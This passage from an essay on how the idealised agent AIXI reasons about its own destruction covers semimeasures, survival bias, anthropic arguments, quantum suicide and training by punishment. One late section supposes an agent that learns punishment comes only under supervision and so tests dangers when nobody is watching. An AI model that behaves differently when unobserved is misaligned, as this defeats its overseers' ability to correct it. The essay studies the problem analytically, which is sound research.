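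When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two amounts are equal, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then gives the recursive value. The choice of reading therefore doesn't affect AIXI's behaviour when rewards range from 0 to 1, but with other reward ranges it can reverse the agent's decision. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The agent gives the first step a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. They calculate that always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3.

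The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so a pessimistic agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance expects at least 1 at every step. If it always takes action 2, it also expects an extra 1 with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on, which gives this policy a value of 4/3. Normalisation removes the risk of death from the model and raises the policy's value to 2.

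| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death, recursive value | 2/3 | Always action 1 |
| Death, iterative value | 0 | Always action 1 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | 4/3 | Always action 2 |
| Normalisation | 2 | Always action 2 |

Under the pessimistic rule, the agent of Theorem 8 is also no longer suicidal. If the designer subtracts 1 from rewards in the range 0 to 1, the worst possible continuation falls from 0 to −1 per step. The robot then values an ending at −1 and living at −0.8, as with an explicit death-state. So the reversal that Martin and colleagues found depends on reading an ending as death, as well as on using semimeasures.

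Wyeth and Hutter prefer neither reading outright. Their own, pessimistic reading has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate the pessimistic value from below for a wide range of goals, whereas this generally fails under the death reading once rewards can be negative. The death reading also requires anyone who gives AIXI a goal other than reward to decide how good each history would be if it ended there. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and that a well-founded form of normalisation might be better. As for the death reading, they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death.

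### What changes in the anvil argument

If the end of the percept stream counts as death, the second premise is false as stated, because AIXI has hypotheses on which its percepts stop and it makes no further choices. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI also treats such an ending as the worst possible outcome. Bensinger describes an agent that can only compare different experiences after the accident. That description is incomplete, because on some hypotheses AIXI predicts no experiences after the accident.

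But the strong conclusion, that AIXI will drop the anvil, fails only if AIXI can represent an ending and also expects it to follow the actions that are in fact fatal. The guarantee in Theorem 7 is for an agent that already knows which actions are fatal, whereas AIXI has to work this out. Let $F$ be a program that simulates physics and stops printing percepts when the processor in the robot's chest breaks. Until that happens, $F$ makes the same predictions as Dai's $E$, in which AIXI keeps control of the arm after the accident, and as $D$, in which AIXI's actions stop having any effect. Experience before the accident therefore cannot change the relative odds of the three.

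If $D$ is $k$ bits longer than $E$, and $F$ is $m$ bits longer, the earlier condition for AIXI to drop the anvil becomes

$$\delta>(2^{-k}+2^{-m})\,V$$

where $V$ is again the reward from leaving the anvil alone and $\delta$ the improvement that $E$ promises. With $V$ at 0.8 and both programs 10 bits longer than $E$, the improvement needed to tempt AIXI doubles from about 0.0008 to about 0.0016. So the possibility of an ending does add some protection, but the amount still depends on program lengths that nobody has calculated.

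The mixture also contains programs that get stuck for reasons unrelated to the robot's hardware. One might stop after the thousandth percept, and another whenever the robot turns left. Suppose programs with 0.1 per cent of the weight stop if AIXI drops the anvil, and others with 0.2 per cent stop if it leaves the anvil alone. AIXI would then assign a higher probability of death to leaving the anvil alone. The definition of semimeasure loss allows this.

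Martin and colleagues define death as a failure of the environment to send a percept, which also doesn't match the accident. When an anvil crushes the processor but spares the camera, signals may still travel down the cable, but the machine that should respond to them has failed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* allows for both kinds of failure. It also gives the policy a chance of producing no action, and interprets this as the agent ceasing to exist, which is closer to what the anvil does. AIXI's calculation has no equivalent, because it is based on the assumption that the policy will return an action after every percept.

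AIXI could still protect itself by believing $F$, even though $F$ incorrectly places the cause of the missing percepts in the environment. A destroyed agent receives no percepts under either explanation, so the mistake would not affect AIXI's choice. But AIXI has no direct evidence of where its percepts would stop, because its history contains only steps at which a percept arrived.

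## Why surviving makes the agent believe it is safe

Each step that AIXI survives counts as evidence about how dangerous its environment is. Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about how survival affects AIXI's estimate of its own chance of death. They call an environment safe if its percept probabilities sum to one after every history, which means the agent cannot die in it. All other environments are risky.

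Theorem 9 shows that in a safe environment, AIXI's estimate of its probability of death converges to zero, as a designer would hope. This holds with probability 1, whatever actions the agent takes. Experience removes the stuck programs from AIXI's mixture. For example, a program that stops after the thousandth percept loses all its weight when percept 1,001 arrives. AIXI's probability for each possible percept converges to the true probability. Since the true probabilities sum to one, the sum of AIXI's probabilities converges to one, and the remainder, which is its probability of death, converges to zero.

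In a risky environment AIXI's estimate also falls towards zero, and there it ought not to.

### The deathless twin

The argument compares a risky environment $\mu$ with its normalised version $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, a twin in which nobody dies. Suppose that at every step $\mu$ gives probability 0.54 to a reward of 1, 0.36 to a reward of 0, and 0.10 to no percept at all. Dividing the first two numbers by 0.9 gives the twin's probabilities, 0.60 and 0.40. Whichever reward arrives, it was 0.9 times as likely in $\mu$ as in the twin, so one survived step multiplies the odds in favour of $\mu$ by 0.9. In general, if $L_i$ is the chance of death at step $i$ according to $\mu$, the odds after $n$ survived steps are

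$$\frac{w_\mu(h_n)}{w_{\text{norm}}(h_n)}=\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\text{norm}}}\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-L_i)$$

where the first fraction on the right is the prior odds. No factor in the product is greater than 1, so the odds can never rise. That is Theorem 10. They fall whenever AIXI survives a step that $\mu$ considers dangerous, and stay put at steps that $\mu$ considers harmless.

With even prior odds, and no other environments in the mixture, the numbers run as follows.

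| Steps survived | Chance of surviving this long in $\mu$ | AIXI's belief in $\mu$ | AIXI's estimate of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If $\mu$ is the true environment, the real danger is 10 per cent in every row. Only a missing percept could move the odds the other way, but the agent no longer exists to update on it. AIXI sees only the histories in which it is still alive, like someone who judges a mountain's danger by talking only to the climbers who came back. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

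The update is sound reasoning. If 1,000 robots start in $\mu$ and 1,000 in the twin, then after 20 steps about 122 of the first group and all of the second are still running. A survivor that gives itself an 11 per cent chance of being in $\mu$ is therefore right about the proportions. About 12 of the 1,122 survivors will die at the next step, which matches the 1.1 per cent risk that each of them expects. But only the 122 in $\mu$ are in danger, and each of them faces nine times the risk it expects and can never discover this from its observations.

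The even starting odds are an assumption; AIXI's actual starting odds depend on program length. For a computable $\mu$, the twin needs at most a fixed number of extra bits, enough to encode "compute $\mu$ and rescale". It may well be shorter than $\mu$, since it doesn't have to describe the risk. If the twin is $k$ bits longer, AIXI starts out favouring $\mu$ by $2^k$ to one. With a 10 per cent risk per step, $\mu$ loses one bit of that advantage every six to seven steps, so a 10-bit advantage is gone after 66 steps.

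Few agents last long enough for this to happen. In this example, the product in the formula, which measures how far the odds have moved, is also the agent's chance of having survived so far. A 10-bit advantage is lost only if AIXI survives when its chance of doing so under $\mu$ was about one in a thousand. A designer who runs a single robot in $\mu$ will probably see it destroyed long before it becomes badly overconfident, but one who runs thousands and keeps those that still work will end up with the overconfident ones.

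### When survival itself has probability zero

Theorem 10 compares only two environments, while Theorem 11 covers the whole mixture. It shows that in a computable risky environment, AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero with probability 1, for any sequence of actions. Martin and colleagues add that this happens regardless of the true chance of death. The proof uses AIXI's particular prior, so unlike the other two theorems, Theorem 11 does not cover every Bayesian agent of this kind.

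But "probability 1" here means probability 1 according to $\mu$, and in the example $\mu$ gives the agent no chance of living for ever, because $0.9^n$ tends to 0 as $n$ grows. A theorem by Wyeth and Hutter helps make this difficulty precise. It shows that a semimeasure fixes exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories taken together, if the missing probability at each point is the chance that the history ends there. In the example, the history then has exactly $n$ percepts with probability $0.1\times 0.9^n$. These probabilities sum to 1 over all $n$, so the probability that the history never ends is 0.

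An estimate can tend to zero only along a history that never ends, and in this environment such histories have probability zero. Theorem 11, taken literally, is therefore vacuously true here, as would be a theorem stating that the estimate tends to one half.

The literal reading does have content when the danger fades quickly. If the chance of death is 10 per cent at the first step and halves at each step after that, an agent has about an 81 per cent chance of never dying. If it survives, its estimate of the danger tends to zero, which is correct because the real danger does too. This holds generally because the chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each step, and that product is zero unless the risks fade to zero. Endless histories on which real danger persists therefore have probability zero under $\mu$, so the literal theorem gives no positive chance of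 an agent that is wrongly certain of its safety in the limit.

The remaining claim is about survivors. Its proof squares the gap between AIXI's predictions and the twin's at each step and adds up the squares over the whole future. In the twin, the expected total is at most $\ln 2\cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$. Since $\mu$ never gives a history more probability than the twin does, the same bound applies in $\mu$. The agent cannot die in the twin, so there the predictions converge with probability 1 in the usual sense. In the 10 per cent environment, about one robot in 38,000 survives 100 steps. A robot that does has received its percepts with exactly the probabilities of the twin, so its beliefs have developed as they would have in the twin.

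For the anvil problem, the table matters more than the limit, because surviving a couple of dozen steps by luck is enough to make AIXI underestimate a danger.

### Living for ever and being immortal

All of this concerns the actions AIXI actually takes. Martin and colleagues point out that an agent can become sure that the actions it is going to take will not kill it, and still believe that a different action would. In their terms, the agent has learned that it will live forever, but its belief about the other action is a reason not to conclude that it is immortal.

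In their example, an agent on a cliff can either stay where it is, which always brings a percept, or jump, which certainly kills it. The agent never jumps. Since the action it takes carries no risk of death in $\mu$, $\mu$ and any rival environment without death predict the same percept with the same probability, and the agent's odds between them never change. If it began with even odds on whether the jump is fatal, it still has even odds after a million steps on the edge. Only an agent that takes risks and survives them comes to believe that it cannot die.

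This is partly reassuring about the anvil, because a robot that believes anvils are fatal and so avoids them will not lose that belief by surviving. However, Martin and colleagues state without qualification that AIXI will never jump, and this claim needs a condition. Their earlier result about avoiding certain death was for an agent that already knows the true environment. AIXI has to weigh the hypothesis that the jump is fatal against rival hypotheses that are not fully defined. Normalisation divides each percept's probability by the sum of all the percepts' probabilities, which after a fatal jump means dividing zero by zero. The formula therefore does not define what the deathless twin predicts at the bottom of the cliff, and each way of filling that gap gives a different twin.

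Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 1 at every step after the jump if it survives, 0 if it dies, and 0.8 if it stays on the cliff. If it assigns probability $p$ to the jump being fatal, the jump is worth $1-p$ per step, so AIXI stays as long as $p$ is above 0.2. An agent that starts with $p = 0.5$ stays and learns nothing about the jump, so its $p$ never changes. One that starts with $p = 0.1$ jumps immediately, without having learned anything about it either.

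It also matters whether beliefs about ordinary risks are tied to beliefs about large ones. Consider three environments with equal weight. In the first, daily wear has a 1 per cent chance of killing the robot at each step, and an anvil is certain to kill it. In the second, only the anvil kills. In the third, nothing does. The robot starts out 67 per cent confident that the anvil is fatal. After 100 steps without an accident, the first environment has lost almost two thirds of its weight relative to the others, and the robot's confidence has dropped to 58 per cent, although it has not gone near an anvil. Its confidence won't drop below 50 per cent, however, because survival away from the anvil is equally likely in the second and third environments. AIXI's hypothesis class is broad enough to contain environments of the second kind, so long survival weakens its belief that the anvil is fatal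 without eliminating it. How much of the belief remains depends on how much weight the prior gave to environments where only the anvil kills.

### Is a program that halts always longer?

Bensinger considers repairing AIXI by adding programs that can halt to its hypothesis class, in the hope that AIXI would come to favour one that halts just after the anvil fills its camera's view. He argues that this fails for the same reason as blank percepts, because the instruction to halt takes extra bits and so the shortest program that fits the past will always lack it.

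Bensinger defends this at greater length in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI. The defender offers the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, which most naturally continues with 2 and then zeros, as a case in which a good predictor expects a stream to run out. Bensinger answers that a shift to zero is mild compared with an ending, which is more like meeting the word "pineapple" after a long list of numbers. Unlike this sequence, a robot's rewards have gone up and down in complicated ways, and every bad stretch so far has ended. He compares the robot to a person who has been burned and cut by a toaster all morning but has seen no evidence that another slice of toast will end the universe.

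Suppose that he is right about the length, and that "stop when the anvil lands" adds 20 bits to the program. The halting program then starts out about a million times less likely than the same program without the rule. If the robot lives for ten years without touching an anvil, the ratio does not change, because both programs give every percept in those years the same probability. The halting program loses no weight, unlike the 10 per cent environment, because it predicted no danger on any step that the robot took. But it gains no weight either, and the one event that would confirm it would also destroy the agent. In the comments under the dialogue, Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death. On these numbers, AIXI has had such a conception from the start, but gives it about a millionth of the weight of the program without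 the rule.

The claim that the halting program is *always* longer is too strong. Wyeth remarked in the same comments that AIXI needs no special instruction for the percepts to end, because they also end when a program gets stuck, and that such a program could in some cases be the most plausible one. The program $F$, which simulates physics and stops printing percepts when the processor breaks, may be one of these programs. If it prints a percept whenever the simulated processor finishes reading a camera frame, it needs no rule about anvils. A program that keeps printing percepts after the processor is gone would then need extra bits to supply them.

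Cyan, a commenter and practising Bayesian statistician, repeated Freeman's point that exceptions to the laws of nature make a program longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight must single out the computer running AIXI anyway, since it has to specify where the actions go in and where the percepts come out. That seems right, and it removes much of the advantage Cyan claimed. Programs on both sides of the argument need the extra length to pick out the computer, so they differ in the length needed to specify what happens at the input and output once the computer is wrecked. This is the same unmeasured quantity that Dai and Freeman disagreed about.

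Another gap in Bensinger's argument is that it doesn't show what the shortest program predicts if it does not halt. He offers several guesses. A robot that has spent its life in a laboratory might expect to go on seeing the laboratory. One whose pictures have been marred by grit on the lens might expect a clearer view with the camera out of the way. Each guess fits the robot's past as well as the halting rule does, and none has been tested, so the choice among them depends only on the prior.

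The prior can also make an agent too cautious. *AIXI can be arbitrarily bad*, an online discussion, describes a prior under which AIXI expects zero reward forever if it stops printing "I am stupid". AIXI therefore never stops, so it never learns that this expectation is wrong.

AIXI's choice can depend on programs much less likely than the shortest one. Suppose the leading program predicts that dropping the anvil will change nothing and that the robot will go on earning 0.8 per step. That program gives AIXI no reason to prefer either action, so less likely programs break the tie. Suppose, again with invented lengths, that the halting rule takes 20 extra bits. It then counts against dropping the anvil by $2^{-20}\times 0.8$, or about 0.0000008. If the clear-view rule takes 15 extra bits and predicts that the reward will rise to 0.81, it counts in favour by $2^{-15}\times 0.01$, or about 0.0000003,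 and the robot leaves the anvil alone. If the clear-view rule needs only 13 extra bits, its contribution rises to about 0.0000012, and the robot drops the anvil. A difference of two bits in a rule that no experience has tested reverses the decision, and a change of universal machine can easily alter program lengths by more than that.

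## Never observing one's own death: Epicurus, survivorship and quantum suicide

Like AIXI, no person has ever observed their own death. Philosophers and physicists have used this fact to argue about how bad death is, how dangerous the past was, and whether a potentially fatal gamble can be worth taking. They were writing about people, but some of what they describe fits a robot better.

### What Epicurus leaves out of the sum

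Epicurus, a Greek philosopher who held that pleasure is the highest good, gave the best-known argument against fearing death in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, around 300 BC. He wrote that everything good or bad for us lies in sensation, and that death ends sensation. While we exist, death has not come, and when it has come, we no longer exist, so he concluded that death is nothing to us.

Thomas Nagel replied in his essay "Death" (1970) that a person can suffer a misfortune without feeling it. He imagined an intelligent adult whose brain injury reduces him to the condition of a contented infant. The patient doesn't mind, but he has lost the life he would otherwise have had. Nagel argued that death is bad for the same reason, a view philosophers call the deprivation account.

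An agent that uses the recursive value function behaves much as the deprivation account suggests. It avoids death, which it counts as 0, only because it expects more from staying alive. A robot that expects 0.8 per step for another 1,000 steps loses 800 by dying, while one that expects 0.05 per step loses 50. The philosopher Papineau makes the same point about people in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*. If a future is valuable to someone because it contains their experiences, a future without those experiences is worth less. Expected value depends on such differences, so the argument doesn't need to show that being dead is bad in itself.

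The value formula also avoids two difficulties for the deprivation account. The first is saying when the harm of death occurs, since the victim is no longer there to suffer it. The agent compares its options before it acts, so it doesn't need to date the harm. The second comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who pointed out that we do not regret the ages before our birth, although we were equally absent from them. AIXI adds up rewards from the present step onwards, so rewards it missed in the past cannot affect its choices. This describes how AIXI chooses, but it doesn't explain why a person should care more about the future than the past, or show that anything is bad *for* the robot. The robot's loss also depends on where its designer put the zero of the reward scale, whereas Nagel thought life was good in itself.

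Epicurus's argument is harder to translate into an agent because it is about fear, which AIXI does not have. He also held that a wise person wants the most pleasant life, not the longest one. A designer could imitate this by having a robot maximise its average reward per step it lives through. That robot would choose one step with a reward of 1 followed by death over 1,000 steps with a reward of 0.8 each.

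An agent can treat death as "nothing to us" in two ways when it calculates the value of an action. It can give death a value of 0 and include it in the average, which lowers the value of a risky action, or it can leave death out and average only over the outcomes in which it survives. Papineau objects that if outcomes without experience did not count at all, ordinary reasoning about risk should ignore them too, and anyone should accept an even chance of death if the survivors come out well. He adds that he could care about his secret garden flourishing after his death even if nobody would ever enjoy it. AIXI is closer to Epicurus on this point, since it cannot care about such a garden when only the rewards it receives count towards its goal.

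### Returning aircraft and missing volcanoes

Survivorship bias arises when we study only the cases that passed some selection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) credits the first description to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied damage to aircraft in the Second World War. Holes in the wings of returning planes showed where a plane could be hit and still fly home. Planes hit in more vital places were missing from the sample because they had not returned.

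In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply this idea to disasters that would have prevented us from existing. No geologist will discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres across hit the Earth in the last million years, because we would not exist if one had. They call this unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow and argue that anyone who estimates the danger from past frequencies alone will underestimate it.

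Their simplest model has a supervolcano that erupts in a given period with probability $P=0.5$. If it erupts, humanity survives with probability $Q=0.1$. Given that we are here, the probability that an eruption took place is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}=\frac{0.05}{0.55}=\frac{1}{11}$$

The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. For disasters that nobody could survive, they recommend "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

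Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this calculation addresses a different problem from ours. 1/11 is the frequency of eruptions that survivors should expect to find if they already know that $P$ is 1/2, whereas we know the frequency and want to find $P$. We also know that life has lasted this long, which would be surprising if $P$ were high.

Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which humanity survived. The table compares $P=1/2$ with $P=1/11$, keeping $Q$ at 0.1.

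| | If $P=1/2$ | If $P=1/11$ | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The anthropic shadow argument relies only on the middle row, where a single eruption does suggest that $P$ is higher than the observed frequency. But survival is much stronger evidence in the other direction, and the record as a whole favours 1/11. Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect and concludes that the observed frequency in a long record is a reliable guide to the true rate.

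Thomas finds the same mistake in work by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall on how long humanity can expect to last. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which favours an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million over one of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues correct for survivorship by assuming that humans lasted long enough to become observers. If we became observers only recently, this correction removes all of that evidence. Thomas answers that our long past is an empirical discovery like any other, and counts as evidence even though we could not have discovered the opposite.

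AIXI updates as Thomas recommends. Each step it survives counts against hypotheses that made survival unlikely. An agent that corrected for the anthropic shadow would judge each hypothesis only by the percepts it predicts given survival. In the earlier example, the environment with a 10 per cent risk of death and its deathless twin predict the same percepts given survival, so the corrected agent would stay at even odds and expect a 5 per cent risk at every step, however long it lived. Of the 2,000 robots in that example, 1,122 are still running after 20 steps, and their average risk is 1.1 per cent, less than a quarter of what the corrected agent would expect.

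For human beings, Thomas's conclusion depends on a contested step. He compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth's volcanoes from safety. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption and Jack could not, but apart from Jack's knowledge that he is Jack, they have essentially the same evidence. Thomas therefore thinks they should reach the same estimate. But eruptions also affect how many people ever live. If Jack did not know who he was, and thought he was equally likely to be anyone in his world, learning that he is Jack would favour a world of 10 people over a world of 100 by ten to one. Thomas replies that we should match our beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and not let the strange case of someone who has forgotten who he is decide the matter. He expects other philosophers to dispute this.

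AIXI avoids the dispute because it already exists when it sets its prior odds, and it doesn't ask which of many observers it is. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If he had picked the ten at random when they were young, and all had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. AIXI's survival is evidence in the same way that the survival of this second group would be.

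A designer can remove this advantage, for example by running thousands of robots and copying the memory of the longest-lived one into a new robot. The new robot would treat the copied history as evidence of safety, although the designer chose that history because the original robot had survived.

### The quantum gun

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of each possible result of a measurement. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Each branch has a weight that is meant to serve as a probability, but philosophers disagree about whether it can. David Lewis thought the theory had trouble explaining probability, while Papineau (2004) argues in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* that it explains probability better than orthodox thinking does.

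In 1997, the physicist Max Tegmark popularized a thought experiment about this theory. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) describes an experimenter facing a gun connected to a particle in two states at once. When the apparatus measures the particle, the gun fires in one branch and does not fire in the other, and then the apparatus resets. After ten rounds with equal weights, the experimenter is alive in one branch out of 1,024. In a single world he would almost certainly be dead, but if there are many worlds, some version of him is certain to be alive. Tegmark concluded that the experimenter should expect to hear a harmless click "with 100% certainty".

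This is quantum suicide, and quantum immortality extends the idea to every cause of death, because there is always some branch in which the patient recovers or the car just misses. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, reports that Everett believed something like this but did not publicise it.

In a 2001 lecture, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", Lewis argued that we should give zero probability to an experience of being dead, since the dead experience nothing. So if many-worlds is true, we should expect to survive everything. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) summarises his warning that the survivor would end up crippled, lonely and deathly ill without ever dying. According to Papineau, Lewis saw this as a reason to hope that many-worlds is false, which is different from evidence that it is false.

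His conclusion does not follow from the fact that no one experiences death. The blog post *Expecting Immortality* (2007) suggests that we can also have a negative expectation, in which we do not expect any further experience. If so, our expectations of future experiences need not add up to 100 per cent. AIXI's semimeasures likewise give no probability to a percept of being dead, and they don't raise the probabilities of the other percepts to bring the total to 100 per cent.

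Papineau's main reply is to another philosopher, Peter J. Lewis, who imagined being invited to join Schrödinger's cat in its box, with an even chance that poison will fill it within the hour. You may face a smaller penalty if you refuse. Peter Lewis argued that on a many-minds theory, a close relative of many-worlds, you should get in, because your only successor will come out unharmed. Papineau answers that on this theory you can still weigh every outcome by its probability, whether or not you have a successor to experience it. A successor who comes out can be certain of having survived, but you decide before you get in, when the probability of survival is still 50 per cent. Papineau calls rescaling it to 100 per cent at that point "premature renormalisation". His one exception is that if a branch could exist only where some mind experienced it, there might be no branch in which you die,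 and you would have no reason to stay out.

Mallah replies that quantum suicide does not increase the amount of consciousness in the branches where the experimenter survives. He calls the amount in a branch its "measure" and takes it to be proportional to the branch's weight. When the gun kills the experimenter in half of the branches, the surviving branches' share of his remaining consciousness rises from a half to the whole, but only because the total has halved.

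To show why this matters, Mallah supposes that the unlucky copies bleed to death over several minutes. While they are dying, the experiment is obviously a bad idea. Their deaths do not help the survivors, so it is still a bad idea once they are dead. The survivors would be no better off if the gun killed instantly, so a quick death cannot make the gamble a good one. The example is persuasive, but it does not prove that everyone must care about total measure. Mallah concedes that nobody's basic preferences can be incorrect, so a person who cared only about how well the surviving copies fare would not be making a logical mistake. He reports that the believers he questioned did want more measure, and had failed to see that the experiment would halve what they had.

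He also has an argument against immortality in general. If we lived for ever, almost all our moments would come after a normal lifespan, so the probability of finding ourselves at an ordinary age would be zero. Tegmark, who accepts quantum suicide but not quantum immortality, agreed that if quantum immortality were true, he would expect to be the oldest person on the planet. This argument is weaker than the one about bleeding, because it depends on treating the present moment as a random draw from all the moments of one's life.

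### The same gamble without quantum physics

Suppose a robot can buy a lottery ticket. With a probability of 10 per cent it survives and receives a reward of 1 at every later step, with no further danger. Otherwise the machine that sells the ticket destroys it at once. If the robot refuses, it receives 0.5 at every step. The value of the ticket depends on how the robot treats its own death:

$$\text{death counts as 0: }\;0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0=0.1\qquad\quad \text{survivors only: }\;\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1}=1$$

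A robot that counts death as 0 refuses the ticket, because 0.1 is less than 0.5. If it instead counts only the futures in which it survives, it buys the ticket, because 1 is more than 0.5.

Planning with a normalised model gives the second result. Once the robot has bought the ticket, the only possible percept has a probability of 0.1 and carries a reward of 1. The normalisation that Martin and colleagues use rescales that probability to 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the robot expects to win for certain, without any theory about branching universes. It would expect the same if the chance of survival were one in a million.

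| How the robot values its options | Ticket | Refusal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death counts as 0 (recursive value) | 0.1 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Only endless futures count, at their original weight (iterative value) | 0.1 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Only surviving futures count, with weights rescaled (normalised model) | 1 | 0.5 | Buy |

The iterative value function leaves out every future in which the robot dies, yet a robot that uses it still rejects the ticket. So the recklessness comes from the rescaling, not simply from leaving death out. In Mallah's terms, the iterative agent uses the amount, while the normalised agent uses the share.

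AIXI as Hutter defines it doesn't normalise, so it refuses the ticket if it believes the stated odds. If it bought the ticket and survived, its Bayesian update would correctly divide by the same 0.1, just as Papineau's successor is right to be certain after leaving the box. The normalised agent does this division before the draw.

Tegmark's conditions for a successful experiment fit the robot well. Bruce (2004) quotes them in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*: the randomness must be quantum, death must come before the victim can learn the result, and the device must be virtually certain to kill, not just injure. The robot does not need quantum randomness, but the other two conditions affect its choice.

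A single percept of warning is enough to change the robot's decision. Suppose a losing robot sees a red light, with a reward of 0, one step before the machine attacks. After that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving each step, still with a reward of 0. The probabilities at the first step now sum to one, so normalisation does not change them, and the robot expects to see the red light with 90 per cent probability. After the red light, the normalised model predicts rewards of 0 for ever. The ticket is therefore worth only 0.1, and the robot refuses it. The robot also refuses if its model represents destruction as a permanently dark screen with a reward of 0, since no probability is then missing.

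A normalised agent can prefer a risk of destruction to an equal risk of damage. Suppose a robot that earns 0.8 per step must choose between two jobs. The first has an even chance of breaking its camera, which would cut its reward to 0.4 per step. The second has an even chance of destroying it instantly. A normalised agent values the first job at 0.6 and the second at 0.8, so it chooses the second. An agent that counts death as 0 values the second job at 0.4, so it chooses the first.

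In quantum suicide, a believer in many worlds thinks that someone with his memories will certainly be alive after the experiment. The robot has only one world, and nine times out of ten nothing is left to collect the reward, so it is wrong to be certain of winning. Papineau's exception still describes the robot's model exactly, because a normalised model has no future in which a percept fails to arrive. Some designers of shutdown mechanisms also want an agent to disregard its own chances of survival, but they intend this from the start, whereas the robot's disregard is an unintended result of its model.

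A designer could also produce the normalised agent by accident. Suppose 1,000 earlier robots bought the ticket. About 100 of them survived and recorded a reward of 1, while the other 900 recorded nothing after the purchase. A program that learns what follows each action by counting recorded percepts will count a reward of 1 in all 100 recorded cases. Data from another 10,000 robots would only strengthen that estimate, because the losers would be missing from those records as well, like the aircraft that never returned in Wald's data. The designer can prevent this by entering each missing record as an outcome with a reward of 0, which brings the estimated value of the ticket back to 0.1.

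## Whether experience can teach the agent to avoid destroying itself

A designer with 1,000 robots can lose some of them and train the rest on the complete records. With only one robot, the designer has to teach it about anvils before an anvil falls on it. In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI, proposes several ways to do this, and Bensinger argues that none is reliable.

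AIXI can learn that an act lowers its reward, because rewards are part of its percepts, but it cannot fully learn that the act destroys the machine that makes its choices, because it has no hypothesis in which a physical machine produces them. Xia thinks this doesn't matter, because AIXI will avoid an act if it expects no reward afterward, whether or not it understands that the act is fatal. The anonymous specialist who answered Bensinger took a similar view. The theorem of Martin and colleagues about missing probability supports them both when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

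The robot can therefore behave safely without understanding its own death, as long as it learns to expect no reward from fatal acts without having to try them.

### Punishing the approach to danger

Xia first proposes a reward button, which Hutter had suggested. A supervisor lowers the reward when AIXI begins to lift an anvil over its head and raises it when AIXI moves away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI is very good at extrapolating, so if approaching eight deadly things has lowered its reward, Xia expects it to predict the same for a ninth.

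Bensinger answers that some dangers give no warning. A robot that looks for a cure for cancer can stay away from cliffs, but one that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement is fatal. AIXI would also be learning what its supervisors consider deadly. If it meets a danger they would not recognise, it will correctly predict that nobody will press the button, and it will have no reason to avoid the danger.

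The punishment may also be too small. Take again the robot that earns 0.8 per step and looks 1,000 steps ahead, so that a reward of 1 per step would gain it 200. It gives probability $q$ to a hypothesis that promises this at the bottom of a cliff, and otherwise expects a punishment that costs it $P$ in total and then a return to normal. It stays on the cliff when

$$(1-q)\,P>200\,q$$

If $q$ is 1 per cent, three steps without reward are enough to deter the robot. If $q$ is 10 per cent, it has to expect 28 such steps, and if $q$ is 50 per cent, more than 250. Bensinger thinks the robot might have to fear a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and he worries that this fear would dominate its behaviour. But the robot would lose all its future reward if it fell, so a robot with this fear would not be overestimating its loss.

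His objection about supervision is harder to answer. AIXI will notice that punishments come when a hand moves towards the button, and will suspect that the edge is harmless when nobody is there. It can test this by walking to the edge alone, which does not kill it. It correctly learns that going there unsupervised brings no punishment, but still learns nothing about the fall. An artificial penalty is therefore safest when the robot cannot test it without also facing the real danger.

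Xia also suggests tricking AIXI by putting it in a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it would expect to return there if it lost the body. Bensinger replies that a fear strong enough to prevent every test could spread to harmless activities. If it did not spread, AIXI might conclude from its other tests that people had once put it in a hell chamber and that this had nothing to do with anvils. The simulation would in effect give AIXI a pessimistic prior, and the designer would have to control how far the pessimism spread.

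### A childhood of harmless damage

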